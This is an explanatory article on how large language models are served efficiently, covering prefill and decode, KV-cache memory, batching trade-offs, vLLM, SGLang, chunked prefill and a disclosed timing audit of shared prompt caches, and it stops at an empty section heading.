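# Inference engineering: how large AI models are served efficiently, and why few people can do it

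## What serving a large language model involves

Inference engineering is the work of running trained AI models for users quickly, cheaply and reliably. Inference means using a trained model to produce output. To train the model, a developer first feeds it enormous amounts of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts text well. Inference doesn't change these weights. When someone types a question into a chatbot, software in a data center runs the question through the model and sends back an answer, usually while doing the same for many other people. The developer pays for training up front, then keeps paying for inference as long as anyone uses the model.

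Philip Kiely's *Inference Engineering* (2026) divides the work into three layers. The runtime layer makes one copy of a model run as efficiently as possible on one machine. It includes the serving engine, which is the software that schedules requests and runs the model, such as the open-source vLLM and SGLang. It also includes kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computation. The infrastructure layer is needed when one copy can no longer handle the traffic. Engineers there add and remove copies as demand changes, and once they need more than a few hundred GPUs, they have to find capacity across regions and cloud companies. The tooling layer is the part that other engineers in the company use, and its designers must decide how much of the underlying system those engineers can adjust.

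Kiely has spent four years at Baseten, which sells inference and also published the book. Baseten benefits when customers believe that they can't get good service just by running a model's weights on rented GPUs, and Kiely argues this in the opening chapter. But Anthropic, which serves its own models, describes the work in much the same way. The projects in its job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer, Inference*, include routing requests across thousands of chips, resizing the fleet with demand, releasing new models to millions of users and getting the software to run on new kinds of hardware.

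Most companies that build products on AI do none of this. They send text to a provider, pay per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and put their effort into prompts, testing and the product around the model. Kiely calls this shared inference. The alternative is a dedicated deployment, in which a company rents GPUs by the hour and runs a model with public weights only for its own application. Kiely advises starting with shared inference and switching only when there is a clear business need, such as heavy traffic, a customized model or a strict requirement on speed or uptime. Kiely also writes that open models are often at least 80 percent cheaper at scale, though that figure calls for some caution because Baseten sells dedicated deployments. Both options require inference engineering, but with shared inference the provider does it.

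### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user pastes a long email into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The serving software first joins the company's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the email and the request into one sequence, with markers that separate the speakers. The layout differs subtly from model to model, and the serving engine has to reproduce it correctly. A tokenizer then converts the text into tokens using a lookup table, without a neural network. Most current models have a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

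Next the request waits in a queue until the engine has room for it. According to Pan and Li (2025) in *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems*, most design problems in the field arise because the length of an answer depends on the text of the prompt in ways nobody can predict, so the engine has to start each request without knowing how much time or memory it will take. Orca and vLLM, described in the next section, are responses to this problem.

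When the request reaches the front, the first phase of computation begins. In prefill, the engine runs the whole prompt through the model at once. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts. One is a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's representation separately. The other is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the representation of "it" can draw on whatever "it" refers to. For attention, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. In Pan and Li's notation the result for one token is

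softmax(q Kᵀ) V

where q is the token's query, and K and V hold the keys and values of the tokens it can draw on. The product q Kᵀ scores how well the query matches each key. The softmax function turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and the result is an average of the values in those proportions.

Once the model has computed a token's keys and values, they never change. The model uses them in every layer to process each later token, so the engine keeps them in GPU memory, in the key-value (KV) cache. Without this cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire conversation for each new token.

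Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer. The last layer gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token at random in proportion to them. This step is called sampling. Developers can adjust it with a setting called temperature. A lower temperature favors the likelier tokens, and at zero the software always takes the token with the highest score.

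The second phase, decode, produces the remaining tokens. The engine feeds the latest token back into the model, runs one pass through all the layers, adds one key and one value per layer to the cache, and samples again. A 500-token summary takes 499 of these passes after prefill, and they can't run in parallel because each one needs the token before it. The loop stops when the model produces a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit. The software turns each token back into text and sends it to the user's screen immediately, so chatbot answers appear a word or so at a time. Pan and Li point out that users may not mind a long total wait if the first words come quickly and the rest keep coming.

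### Why prefill and decode hit different limits

A GPU can run short of arithmetic capacity, the number of operations it can perform per second, or memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second it can move from its main memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The model's weights are stored in main memory, and the GPU has to move them to those circuits in every pass.

During prefill, the GPU fetches each weight once and applies it to every token in the prompt, so a few hundred tokens keep the arithmetic circuits busy. *DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that a single 512-token prompt was enough to occupy an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, when running a model with 13 billion parameters. Beyond that length, adding a second prompt to the pass made both users wait longer without improving efficiency.

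Decode moves a similar amount of data but performs far fewer operations on it, because each pass handles one new token per request. According to Kiely, the H100, NVIDIA's successor to the A100, can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations for each byte. A computation that needs fewer operations per byte leaves arithmetic circuits idle until more data arrives. Decoding for one user needs about one operation per byte, because each weight takes up two bytes and, as *Inference Arithmetic* explains, is used in one multiplication and one addition per token.

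Engineers therefore call prefill compute-bound and decode memory-bound, though both have exceptions. A very short prompt doesn't fill the GPU's arithmetic circuits, and decode can become compute-bound if enough users share a pass. This sharing is called batching, and it is the basic way to make serving efficient, because the GPU fetches each weight once and uses it for the next token of every user in the batch.

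### How engineers measure a service

Users experience the two phases as separate delays. Time to first token (TTFT) is the wait before the answer begins. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap between tokens after that. Zhong and colleagues calculate the total time for a request as the TTFT plus the product of the TPOT and the number of tokens generated in decode.

TTFT includes time in the queue, and queues behave badly near full load. For a GPU that does nothing but prefill, with prompts of equal length arriving at random, Zhong and colleagues take the average from standard queueing theory:

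average TTFT = D + R D² / (2 (1 − R D))

Here D is the time to process one prompt and R is the number of requests per second. If a prompt takes 0.2 seconds to process, the average user waits about 0.27 seconds at two requests per second, and most of that is computation. The wait rises to 0.6 seconds at four requests per second and 1.1 seconds at four and a half. That last increase in traffic is only an eighth, but it nearly doubles the wait, even though the GPU is still idle a tenth of the time.

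Engineers usually state delays as percentiles because averages hide the worst cases. A 99th-percentile TTFT of two seconds means that one request in a hundred waits longer than that. A latency target is a percentile limit that a service commits to meeting. Targets vary a good deal, even for the same model. MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, sets two levels for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The server test allows three seconds for the first token and 80 milliseconds for each later token, while the interactive test allows two seconds and 15 milliseconds. All four limits apply at the 99th percentile.

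A model that produces a token every 15 milliseconds writes much faster than anyone reads. Even the looser limit of 30 milliseconds that MLCommons sets for a small Llama model works out to about 1,600 words a minute, roughly six times the 250 that Zhong and colleagues give as human reading speed. But people never read much of what models now write. A coding agent may call a model many times to carry out one instruction, and each call adds to the user's wait.

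The provider, for its part, watches throughput, the tokens produced per second by a GPU or by a whole system. Throughput sets the cost per token, since the GPU costs the same per hour however many tokens come out of it. ("Tokens per second" on its own is ambiguous, as Kiely warns. Most people use it for the speed one user sees, but it can also mean the output of the entire service.)

Goodput counts only the requests that meet their latency targets, since high throughput is of little use if the tokens arrive late. In one test, Zhong and colleagues ran a 13-billion-parameter model on a single A100, with 512-token prompts and 64-token answers to simulate article summarization. They required 90 percent of requests to meet the targets for both TTFT and TPOT. The GPU could sustain about 1.6 requests per second. A GPU that handled only prefill sustained 5.6 within the TTFT target, and one that handled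 only decode sustained 10 within the TPOT target. Two prefill GPUs and one decode GPU would therefore handle 10 requests per second together, or 3.3 per GPU, about twice the goodput of a GPU that runs both phases. Much of the loss on the shared GPU came from interference between prefill and decode.

### A 70-billion-parameter model on one GPU

A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), has 70 gigabytes of weights. They fit on one H100, for which NVIDIA lists 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. NVIDIA also lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but according to a footnote in its datasheet, this figure assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping weights that are zero. For an ordinary model, the figure to use is the one without sparsity, which is half as large, about 1,979 trillion.

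Decode has to read all the weights for each token. Reading 70 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second takes about 21 milliseconds, so a single user can receive at most about 48 tokens per second. Faster arithmetic circuits would not raise this limit. The arithmetic for one token takes two operations for each of 70 billion weights, or 140 billion operations, which the H100 can do in about 0.07 milliseconds. Its arithmetic circuits are idle for the remaining 99.7 percent of the time.

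Prefill is much faster than decode on the same hardware. A 2,000-token prompt needs 2,000 times as much arithmetic as a single token, which takes at least 0.14 seconds, but the weights only have to be read from memory once. Decoding an answer of the same length takes at least 42 seconds, about 300 times as long.

Dividing 21 milliseconds by 0.07 shows that roughly 295 users could share one reading of the weights before arithmetic became the limit. *How fast can an LLM go?* derives the same threshold in general form and notes that it hardly depends on the model, because a bigger model takes proportionally longer both to read and to compute. Kiely's 16-bit calculation also gave 295 because going from 16 bits to 8 halves the bytes per weight and doubles the H100's rate of arithmetic, so both times halve.

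On paper, then, this GPU could serve nearly 300 people at about the speed of one. It can't, because it runs out of memory long before that. The weights leave 10 gigabytes free, and every conversation needs room for its KV cache. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B shows how much. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) it has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values (key-value heads), and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives the size of each head as 128 numbers. With 16-bit values, which take two bytes, one token of conversation needs

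80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

or about 328 kilobytes. Ten gigabytes will hold some 30,500 tokens, which is 15 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. Even that is generous, since the engine needs some working memory of its own.

The practical limit is therefore around 15 users, rather than the 295 that the arithmetic would have allowed. Llama already reduces the size of the cache by having its 64 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values, and the Llama paper gives the smaller cache as one reason for this design. If each head had its own set, the cache would be eight times as large, and the free memory would not hold even two of these conversations. Even with this sharing, a conversation of 128,000 tokens, the longest Llama 3.1 accepts, would need about 42 gigabytes of cache, four times the memory this GPU has left.

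### Why latency and throughput pull against each other

With 15 conversations running, each decode pass on this H100 reads 70 gigabytes of weights and almost 10 of cache, which takes about 24 milliseconds. Each user gets 42 tokens per second, down from 48 at best for someone alone on the GPU, while total output rises from 48 to about 630 tokens per second. Any provider would accept that trade. The slowdown for each user stays small because the GPU's memory fills up before there are enough conversations to slow each pass much further.

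That cost is easier to see with two GPUs. Splitting the model across two H100s doubles the bandwidth and leaves 90 gigabytes for cache instead of 10, enough for 137 conversations of 2,000 tokens. The table gives the results of the same calculation for this pair, assuming each GPU costs $3 per hour. The figures are upper limits because they leave out the traffic between the two GPUs, the time spent on prefill and everything else that keeps real systems below their rated speed.

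| Conversations at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per GPU | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 47 | $17.60 |
| 16 | 83 | 670 | $1.25 |
| 46 | 67 | 1,540 | $0.54 |
| 137 | 42 | 2,870 | $0.29 |

From the top row to the bottom, each user's speed falls by more than half and the cost per token falls by a factor of sixty. All users in a decode pass share the weights, but, as imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* puts it, "every user still brings their own KV cache", and the pass has to read each one. Each extra conversation therefore makes the pass a little longer for everyone in it. If the batch grew past the arithmetic limit, each addition would also lengthen the pass by its full share of computation.

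New requests also slow the batch because their prompts need prefill. On the single H100 above, prefill for a 2,000-token prompt takes about as long as seven decode passes. If the engine runs it all at once, every answer in progress stalls for that time. Zhong and colleagues found that adding a single prefill job to a batch of decoding requests markedly slowed both the prefill and the decoding.

A provider's latency target limits how far down the table it can go. To meet the limit of 15 milliseconds per token in MLPerf's interactive test, it would have to stop at the third row, with 46 conversations, and give up nearly half of the throughput the hardware could deliver. Under the 80-millisecond limit, it could fill the memory. The single H100 could not meet the 15-millisecond limit for even one user, since reading the weights alone takes 21 milliseconds. The bottom row is the obvious choice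 for work with no user waiting, such as transcribing a back catalog of podcasts. If a company has enough of both kinds of work, Kiely recommends two separate deployments of the same model, one tuned for speed and one for volume.

Engineers draw this trade-off as a curve. *A2Optimizer* (Lee, Jeun and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form. Most of the team works at a2sys, which sells access to models it runs on its own GPUs. The horizontal axis is interactivity, the tokens per second that each user receives (1/TPOT), and the vertical axis is throughput per GPU. The engineer fixes a configuration of the serving system, keeps one request in progress at all times, measures both quantities, and plots a point, then repeats this with more simultaneous requests, up to about 64. As the number of requests rises, the point moves up and to the left. Doing this for many configurations gives a cloud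 of points. Its upper edge is the Pareto frontier, the points where no other configuration is better on one axis without being worse on the other. A limit on TPOT is a vertical line on this plot. Only points on the line or to its right meet the target, and the height of the frontier where it crosses the line is the highest throughput per GPU possible within that limit.

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, publishes such curves from tests it reruns every night. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) explains the economics by comparing a city bus with a Ferrari. The two may cost about as much to own, but the bus spreads its cost over dozens of passengers. The tests had limits at launch. Their prompts were random sequences, so the results left out the savings that real services get when many prompts begin with the same text. NVIDIA and AMD also lent hardware and submitted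 the server settings, although SemiAnalysis asked them to keep the settings close to those in their public guides.

The curve helps in checking marketing claims, because a cost per token means little without the speed at which it was measured. NVIDIA, citing SemiAnalysis results from April 2026, advertises its newer B200 as about 4.5 times cheaper than the H100 for GPT-OSS 120B, at $0.02 per million tokens against $0.09. But the H100 figure is for 66 tokens per second per user and the B200 figure is for 55, and the two chips ran different serving engines. The B200 is very probably still cheaper, but part of the gap may come from the slower speed and the different software, so the two prices don't show by how much.

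AI companies also sell different positions on the curve. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the usual output speed from the same model at a higher price, which for Claude Fable 5.2 is $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises the same "up to 2.5x" for GPT-5.6 Sol. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) attributes such modes to smaller batches on ordinary hardware, with a higher price to make up for the lost throughput. This fits the table above reasonably well, where going from a full batch to a single user speeds up the answer by a factor of 2.3. But providers can also speed up decode with techniques such as speculative decoding, so smaller batches may not be the whole explanation.

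Choosing a batch size only moves a service along its curve. Most of inference engineers' work aims to raise the curve, so that the same GPUs produce more tokens at every speed. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which software changes alone multiplied DeepSeek-R1's throughput per GPU by 14 on the same hardware. They also explain that the best settings depend on the model, the hardware, the traffic and the latency target, so engineers have to search for them again when any one of these changes.

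## Orca and vLLM: batching requests and managing memory

The single H100 in the last section could serve 15 people only if its engine kept every place in the batch filled and wasted almost none of the memory. Early engines for language models left places empty and wasted much of the memory. Orca, which researchers in Seoul presented in 2022, addressed the empty places, and vLLM, which came out of Berkeley a year later, addressed the wasted memory. The main open-source engines now use both ideas.

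### Model serving before language models

When a typical model was small and returned a single label or score, researchers were already studying how to serve models. *Clipper* (2016) describes a Berkeley system that sat between applications and their models, returned predictions in under 20 milliseconds, and roughly matched the speed of Google's TensorFlow Serving. Clipper already batched requests. Mo (2026), in *Building Open Source Inference Serving Systems*, explains that Clipper raised the batch size gradually while predictions met the latency target and cut it sharply when they came late. It also stored past predictions, so a repeated query needed no computation.

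Mo contributed to Clipper's code and in 2019 started Ray Serve at the company Anyscale. Ray Serve ran each copy of a model as a long-lived process, restarted copies that crashed, and let engineers chain models together. Mo later helped lead vLLM and co-founded a company around it, so Mo's account of vLLM's success comes from an interested party.

The models that serving systems ran in this period took about the same time for every input. Clockwork, a 2020 system that Mo describes, used this to plan each computation in advance, and it met a 100-millisecond target for 99.9999 percent of requests while serving thousands of models. This kind of planning doesn't work for language models, because one answer may be 10 tokens long and the next 4,000.

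### Why fixed batches waste the GPU

NVIDIA's FasterTransformer library had very fast kernels but batched requests in the older way. It took a group of requests, ran prefill for all of them, decoded until the longest answer was complete, and only then started the next group.

Suppose a GPU has room for three requests and four arrive together. Request A needs six decode steps, B needs three, C needs two and D needs four. The table shows which request occupies each place in the batch at each step, leaving out prefill.

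| Decode step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed batch, place 1 | A | A | A | A | A | A | D | D | D | D |
| Fixed batch, place 2 | B | B | B | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Fixed batch, place 3 | C | C | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Re-formed batch, place 1 | A | A | A | A | A | A | | | | |
| Re-formed batch, place 2 | B | B | B | – | – | – | | | | |
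| Re-formed batch, place 3 | C | C | D | D | D | D | | | | |

With fixed batches, the work takes ten steps, and half of the 30 places produce nothing. An empty place saves almost no time, since every step still reads all the weights. If the engine gives C's place to D as soon as C finishes, the work takes six steps and only three places stay empty. Fixed batches also make users wait longer. D waits six steps to begin instead of two, and because FasterTransformer returned nothing until the whole batch was done, the person who sent C waits until step 6 for an answer that was complete at step 2.

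### Orca re-forms the batch at every step

The lower half of the table shows Orca's method, developed by Yu and colleagues at Seoul National University and the company FriendliAI. After each pass through the model, the scheduler removes finished requests, admits waiting ones if there is memory for them, and runs the next pass on the updated batch. Yu and colleagues called this iteration-level scheduling, though most engineers now call it continuous batching.

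The requests in such a batch are at different points, which makes them harder to process together. One may be on its twelfth token and another on its nine-hundredth, while a third still needs prefill. This doesn't matter for most of the model, because the feed-forward layers treat each token separately, so the engine can stack the tokens from all the requests and multiply them by the weights together. For attention, though, the engine has to read a separate cache for each request, and the caches differ in length. Orca therefore runs attention request by request and batches everything else.

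On a 175-billion-parameter model, the size of GPT-3, Orca reached 36.9 times the throughput of FasterTransformer at the same latency, according to Mo. Mo puts the usual gain lower, at 2 to 10 times when answer lengths vary a lot. Re-forming the batch would save nothing if every request arrived at the same moment and needed an answer of the same length.

### How vLLM stores the cache in blocks

An engine can fill an empty place in the batch only if it has memory for the new request's KV cache. Like its predecessors, Orca reserved one continuous block of memory for each request, large enough for the longest text the model could handle.

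Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, examined how much memory this wastes. One of their test models, OPT-13B, needs about 800 kilobytes of cache per token. On an A100 with 40 gigabytes, the weights leave room for about 15,700 tokens. The model accepts up to 2,048 tokens, so an engine that reserves the maximum for each request can hold only seven requests, even if every answer stops after 50 tokens. Some of the memory is reserved for tokens that a request will produce later, some is reserved but never used, and some is in gaps between reservations that are too small for a new request. In the systems Kwon and colleagues measured, only 20.4 to 38.2 percent of the cache memory held real data.

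Their solution, PagedAttention, is based on how operating systems manage memory. An operating system lets each program behave as if it had one continuous stretch of memory, but stores the program's data in small pages wherever there is room and keeps a table of where they are. vLLM does the same with the KV cache. When it starts, it divides the free GPU memory into blocks of equal size, each with space for the keys and values of 16 tokens by default. Every request has a block table that lists its blocks in order.

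Kwon and colleagues illustrate this with blocks of four tokens and the seven-token prompt "Four score and seven years ago our". Prefill needs two blocks, and the engine can take any two that are free, here 7 and 1. It stores the first four tokens in block 7 and the other three in block 1, then records this in the request's table. Prefill also produces the next word, "fathers". The first decode pass processes that word and puts its key and value in the last free position of block 1. Block 1 is now full, so when the second pass processes "brought", the engine takes another free block, number 3, and adds it to the table. When the answer ends, all three blocks become available to other requests.

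Because all blocks are the same size, any free block suits any request and no unusable gaps form. The only waste is in each request's last block, where at most 15 of the 16 positions are empty. Mo puts the total waste at under 4 percent. The method slows down attention because the kernel has to look up where each block is. Kwon and colleagues found that their attention kernel took 20 to 26 percent longer than FasterTransformer's, but the larger batches more than made up for it.

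Two requests can also share a block. Suppose a user asks for two alternative replies to one email. Both replies have the same prompt, so their block tables can list the same blocks, and vLLM counts how many tables use each one. When vLLM has to add the first reply's text to the prompt's last, partly filled block, the count is two, so it copies the block for that reply and reduces the count to one. It can then write the second reply into the original. Operating systems use the same technique, known as copy-on-write. With short prompts, sharing saved only 6 to 10 percent of the blocks when the engine generated several answers per request. It saved 38 to 55 percent with beam search, which develops several candidate answers in parallel and repeatedly drops the weakest, because the surviving candidates share much of their text.

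Because vLLM allocates memory as requests need it instead of reserving it all in advance, the requests in progress may together outgrow the GPU's memory. vLLM then pauses the request that arrived last and frees all of its blocks, since the request couldn't continue with only some of them. It can copy the blocks to the computer's main memory and bring them back later, or delete them and recompute them. Recomputing is relatively quick because the engine treats the prompt and the unfinished answer as one long prompt and rebuilds the whole cache in a single prefill pass. With blocks of 16 to 64 tokens, the two methods performed about equally well.

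Kwon and colleagues tested vLLM on A100s with OPT models of 13, 66 and 175 billion parameters and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. They report 2 to 4 times the throughput of FasterTransformer and Orca at the same latency, but the gain depended heavily on the comparison. With request lengths from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, vLLM handled up to 22 times as many requests per second as FasterTransformer, and 2.7 to 8 times as many as a version of Orca that reserved memory for the maximum length.

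The comparison with Orca calls for some caution because Orca's code wasn't public, so Kwon and colleagues had to write their own versions. One version was given the length of every answer in advance, information no real engine has, and vLLM still handled 1.7 to 2.7 times as many requests. vLLM's advantage therefore probably didn't come only from a weak imitation of Orca's memory management. The advantage was smaller for the 175-billion-parameter model with short requests, because the model's eight GPUs had 264 gigabytes left for the cache, and even an engine that wasted memory could form batches large enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy.

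### What engines do now

New engines now start from the methods in both papers. vLLM used continuous batching from the beginning. NVIDIA's newer TensorRT-LLM also has it, under the name "in-flight batching", and Hugging Face's engine later adopted cache management similar to vLLM's. A large gain over fixed batches or full reservation is therefore little evidence of how an engine compares with its current rivals. For example, Mo reports from a 2026 simulation that paging fits 3.9 to 5.6 times as many requests into memory as reserving space for 8,192 tokens per request. This confirms that paging works, but it doesn't help in choosing between engines that all use it.

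PagedAttention was designed for models in which every layer stores the same amount of cache for every token. In some newer models, certain layers use only a fixed number of recent tokens, and others replace the growing cache with a summary of constant size. Dividing memory the same way for all layers wastes much of it in these models. Jenga, an extension of vLLM that Mo and colleagues published in 2025, gives each kind of layer its own share of memory and discards cached data for tokens that a layer no longer uses. It raised throughput on such models by a factor of 1.46 on average.

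### Splitting long prompts into chunks

Even with continuous batching, prefill for one request could still hold up the answers to others. Early vLLM arguably made this worse, because whenever memory became free, it ran prefill for waiting requests before returning to the answers in progress. This kept batches large, which helped throughput, but *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) reports answers that froze for several seconds. Orca could process prompts and answers in the same pass, but that didn't help much, because a long prompt slows the pass for every request in it.

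Sarathi-Serve, their scheduler, limits the number of tokens in each pass. It first includes one token for every answer in progress, then continues any prompt it has already begun, and gives any remaining room to new prompts. With a limit of 512 tokens and 32 answers in progress, each pass has room for 480 prompt tokens. A scientific article of 7,059 tokens, the median in one of their datasets, would take 15 passes, and all 32 answers would gain a token in each. The prompt tokens add relatively little time because decode leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity idle. Agrawal and colleagues found that adding a whole prompt to a decode pass could make the pass take up to 28 times as long, whereas adding chunks had a much smaller effect.

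Choosing the limit takes some testing. A low limit keeps answers coming at a steady pace, but it splits a prompt into more chunks, and each chunk has to reread the cache of all the earlier ones. The hardware also matters, because GPUs multiply matrices in tiles of fixed size. In some cases, a chunk of 257 tokens took 32 percent longer than one of 256 because the extra token needed a new row of tiles.

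Agrawal and colleagues measured how many requests per second each system could handle while keeping the 99th-percentile gap between tokens below a limit. Sarathi-Serve handled 2.6 times as many as the vLLM of the time for Mistral-7B on one A100, up to 3.7 times as many for the 34-billion-parameter Yi on two A100s, and up to 5.6 times as many for Falcon-180B on eight GPUs. Falcon-180B was split into two stages on separate machines, and passes of even length also kept each stage from waiting long for the other.

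vLLM has since adopted chunked prefill. Mo tested it on an H200, a later NVIDIA GPU, by sending a 50,000-token prompt while the engine was writing short answers to other requests. Without chunking, the 99th-percentile gap between tokens rose to 218 milliseconds. With 512-token chunks it was 62 milliseconds, and the long prompt's first token took 15 percent longer to arrive. Chunks of 8,192 tokens gave a gap of 728 milliseconds, which is much worse than no chunking at all, so an operator who turns the feature on with a poor setting can do harm. Some large services avoid the conflict by running prefill and decode on separate GPUs, as DeepSeek does.

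### Reusing the cache between requests

Early engines deleted a request's cache once the answer was complete. The next request often begins with the same text, such as an application's standing instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation. With prefix caching, the engine keeps the keys and values and skips prefill for the part of a new prompt it has already processed.

A new prompt must match the cached one from the first token. Each token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so after one changed word, the rest of the cache can't be used. A developer who puts the current time at the top of the instructions therefore gets almost no reuse. Moving that line to the end preserves most of the reuse.

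*SGLang* (2023), which introduced the engine of that name, describes RadixAttention, a method that arranges cached text as a tree. Two conversations in the same application share a branch for the instructions and split where the users' messages differ. When a request arrives, the engine follows the tree from the root for as long as the text matches, reuses the cache for that part, runs prefill on the rest and adds the result as a new branch. If memory runs short, it deletes the ends of branches first, starting with those unused the longest, so shared openings last longer than individual conversations. Cached text and running requests share the same memory, and if enough requests are waiting, the engine will delete all the cached text that running requests don't need.

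The order of requests also affects how much the engine can reuse, because switching between unrelated prompts pushes useful text out of memory. SGLang therefore serves the waiting request with the longest match with cached text first. Its developers proved that this order gives the best possible cache hit rate for a batch known in advance, provided the cache can hold the longest request. But a request with an unusual prompt may wait a very long time while better matches keep arriving, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

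In the paper's benchmarks, SGLang found 50 to 99 percent of prompt tokens in the cache and achieved up to 6.4 times the throughput of other systems, partly because of other features such as faster generation of text in a fixed format. There was almost no speedup for conversations with long answers, because prefix caching doesn't shorten decode. Results from real traffic are more modest and probably a better guide. Over a month on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, SGLang found 74.1 percent of prompt tokens in the cache for one model and 52.4 percent for another. For the model with the higher rate, the first token arrived 1.7 times as fast on average.

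vLLM gets a similar result without a tree. It computes a short fingerprint for each block from the block's tokens and the fingerprint of the block before it, so two blocks match only if all the text up to that point is the same. In a 2026 test by Mo, a repeated prompt of 100,000 tokens took 0.28 seconds to produce its first token, compared with 4.5 seconds the first time. (The slower figure comes from a single measurement.) Savings of this size matter most for long documents and for coding agents, which send a long and growing history with every call.

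### Caches shared between strangers

Prefix caching makes a request faster if someone has recently sent one with the same opening. If a provider shares one cache among all its customers, anyone who can measure response times can learn something about what other people have sent.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether this was possible in practice. A "victim" sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and an "attacker" then sent one with the same first 95 percent and a different ending. The attacker requested only one token, so the response time was the time to first token. For comparison, the attacker also sent random prompts that nobody could have sent before. The team collected 250 timings of each kind. Without a shared cache, the two sets of timings should have looked alike. The team reported a cache only when a difference as large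 as the one they measured would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. They began with a single account in both roles, then used two users in one organization, and finally two unconnected users. Each test cost less than $10.

In September and October 2024 they audited 17 providers and found caching at eight. Seven of the eight shared a cache across all users: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. For OpenAI and Azure, this applied to an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared a cache only within an organization, as both companies had documented. One of Gu's co-authors had co-founded Together AI, where the audit found no caching. According to the paper, the company had no influence on the work and the team tested every provider the same way.

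The team told the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. The count of seven therefore describes the autumn of 2024 and may be out of date for any particular company. It may also have been too low, because the timing test failed to detect a cache that DeepSeek openly used and kept separate for each user.

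The leak let an attacker check a guess about how someone else's prompt began, but not read the prompt directly. Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct prompts one token at a time and failed, because they couldn't reliably detect a single extra token in the cache. Each attempt also put the guessed text into the cache, which spoiled repeat measurements. Short prompts were hard to detect. The researchers thought the risk was greater for standard forms, where an attacker already knows most of the text and needs to guess only a name or a diagnosis.

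Giving every user a separate cache eliminates this leak. Gu and colleagues expect it to slow responses only slightly, since strangers rarely send long prompts that begin alike. The main exception is people using the same application, whose prompts all begin with its instructions. But those requests usually reach the provider through the developer's account, so a cache for each organization keeps most of the time saved by sharing. The developer then has to trust everyone in the organization, or set up separate organizations for groups that shouldn't see each other's data.

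### From research project to company

The version of vLLM that Kwon and colleagues described in 2023 had 8,500 lines of Python and 2,000 lines of C++ and CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs. They released vLLM as open source that June. Mo attributes its rapid spread partly to its speed and partly to an interface that copied OpenAI's, which let developers move an application to vLLM by changing one web address. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, eight of its ten official inference partners were running vLLM.

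Much of the work after the paper was maintenance. Mo describes memory leaks of a few kilobytes per request that eventually crashed a server, an added logging statement that could cut throughput by 10 percent or more, and calculations that were correct on an A100 but wrong on an H100. By the end of 2024 the code had so many special cases for particular models that the team rewrote the engine. The team took most of 2025 to get from the first public version of the rewrite to removing the old engine.

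Chip companies had a reason to help, since they would lose customers if a popular engine didn't support their hardware. AMD, Intel and Amazon all contributed code for their own chips. The project had more than 1,000 contributors in May 2025, when the PyTorch Foundation became its host, and about 2,590 a year later. Those totals include people who made a single small change. Mo says "over 15" people at six or more organizations worked on vLLM full time in 2025, which better indicates how many kept it running. Since then, coding agents have begun to build rival engines.

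In January 2026 Inferact raised $150 million in its first funding round, at a valuation of $800 million, to build a business on vLLM, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026). *Inferact Announces $150 Million Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, gives the same figures. Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed led the round. Andreessen Horowitz had also supported the original research with a gift, according to the vLLM paper's acknowledgments. Analytics India Magazine's *Andreessen-Backed Inferact Raises $150 Mn to Develop Next-Gen Commercial Inference Engine* names Mo, Kwon, Kaichao You and Roger Wang, all vLLM maintainers, as founders.

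RadixArk, whose products build on SGLang, followed in May with a $100 million first round led by Accel. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for its valuation of $400 million. Nvidia and AMD, which make competing chips, both invested. Chowdhry (2026), in *RadixArk Launches With $100 Million In Seed Funding*, names Ying Sheng and Banghua Zhu as the founders. Sheng also co-wrote the vLLM paper, so Inferact and RadixArk, which now sell services around rival engines, each have a founder who worked on it.

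## Speculative decoding and lower precision: making each token cheaper

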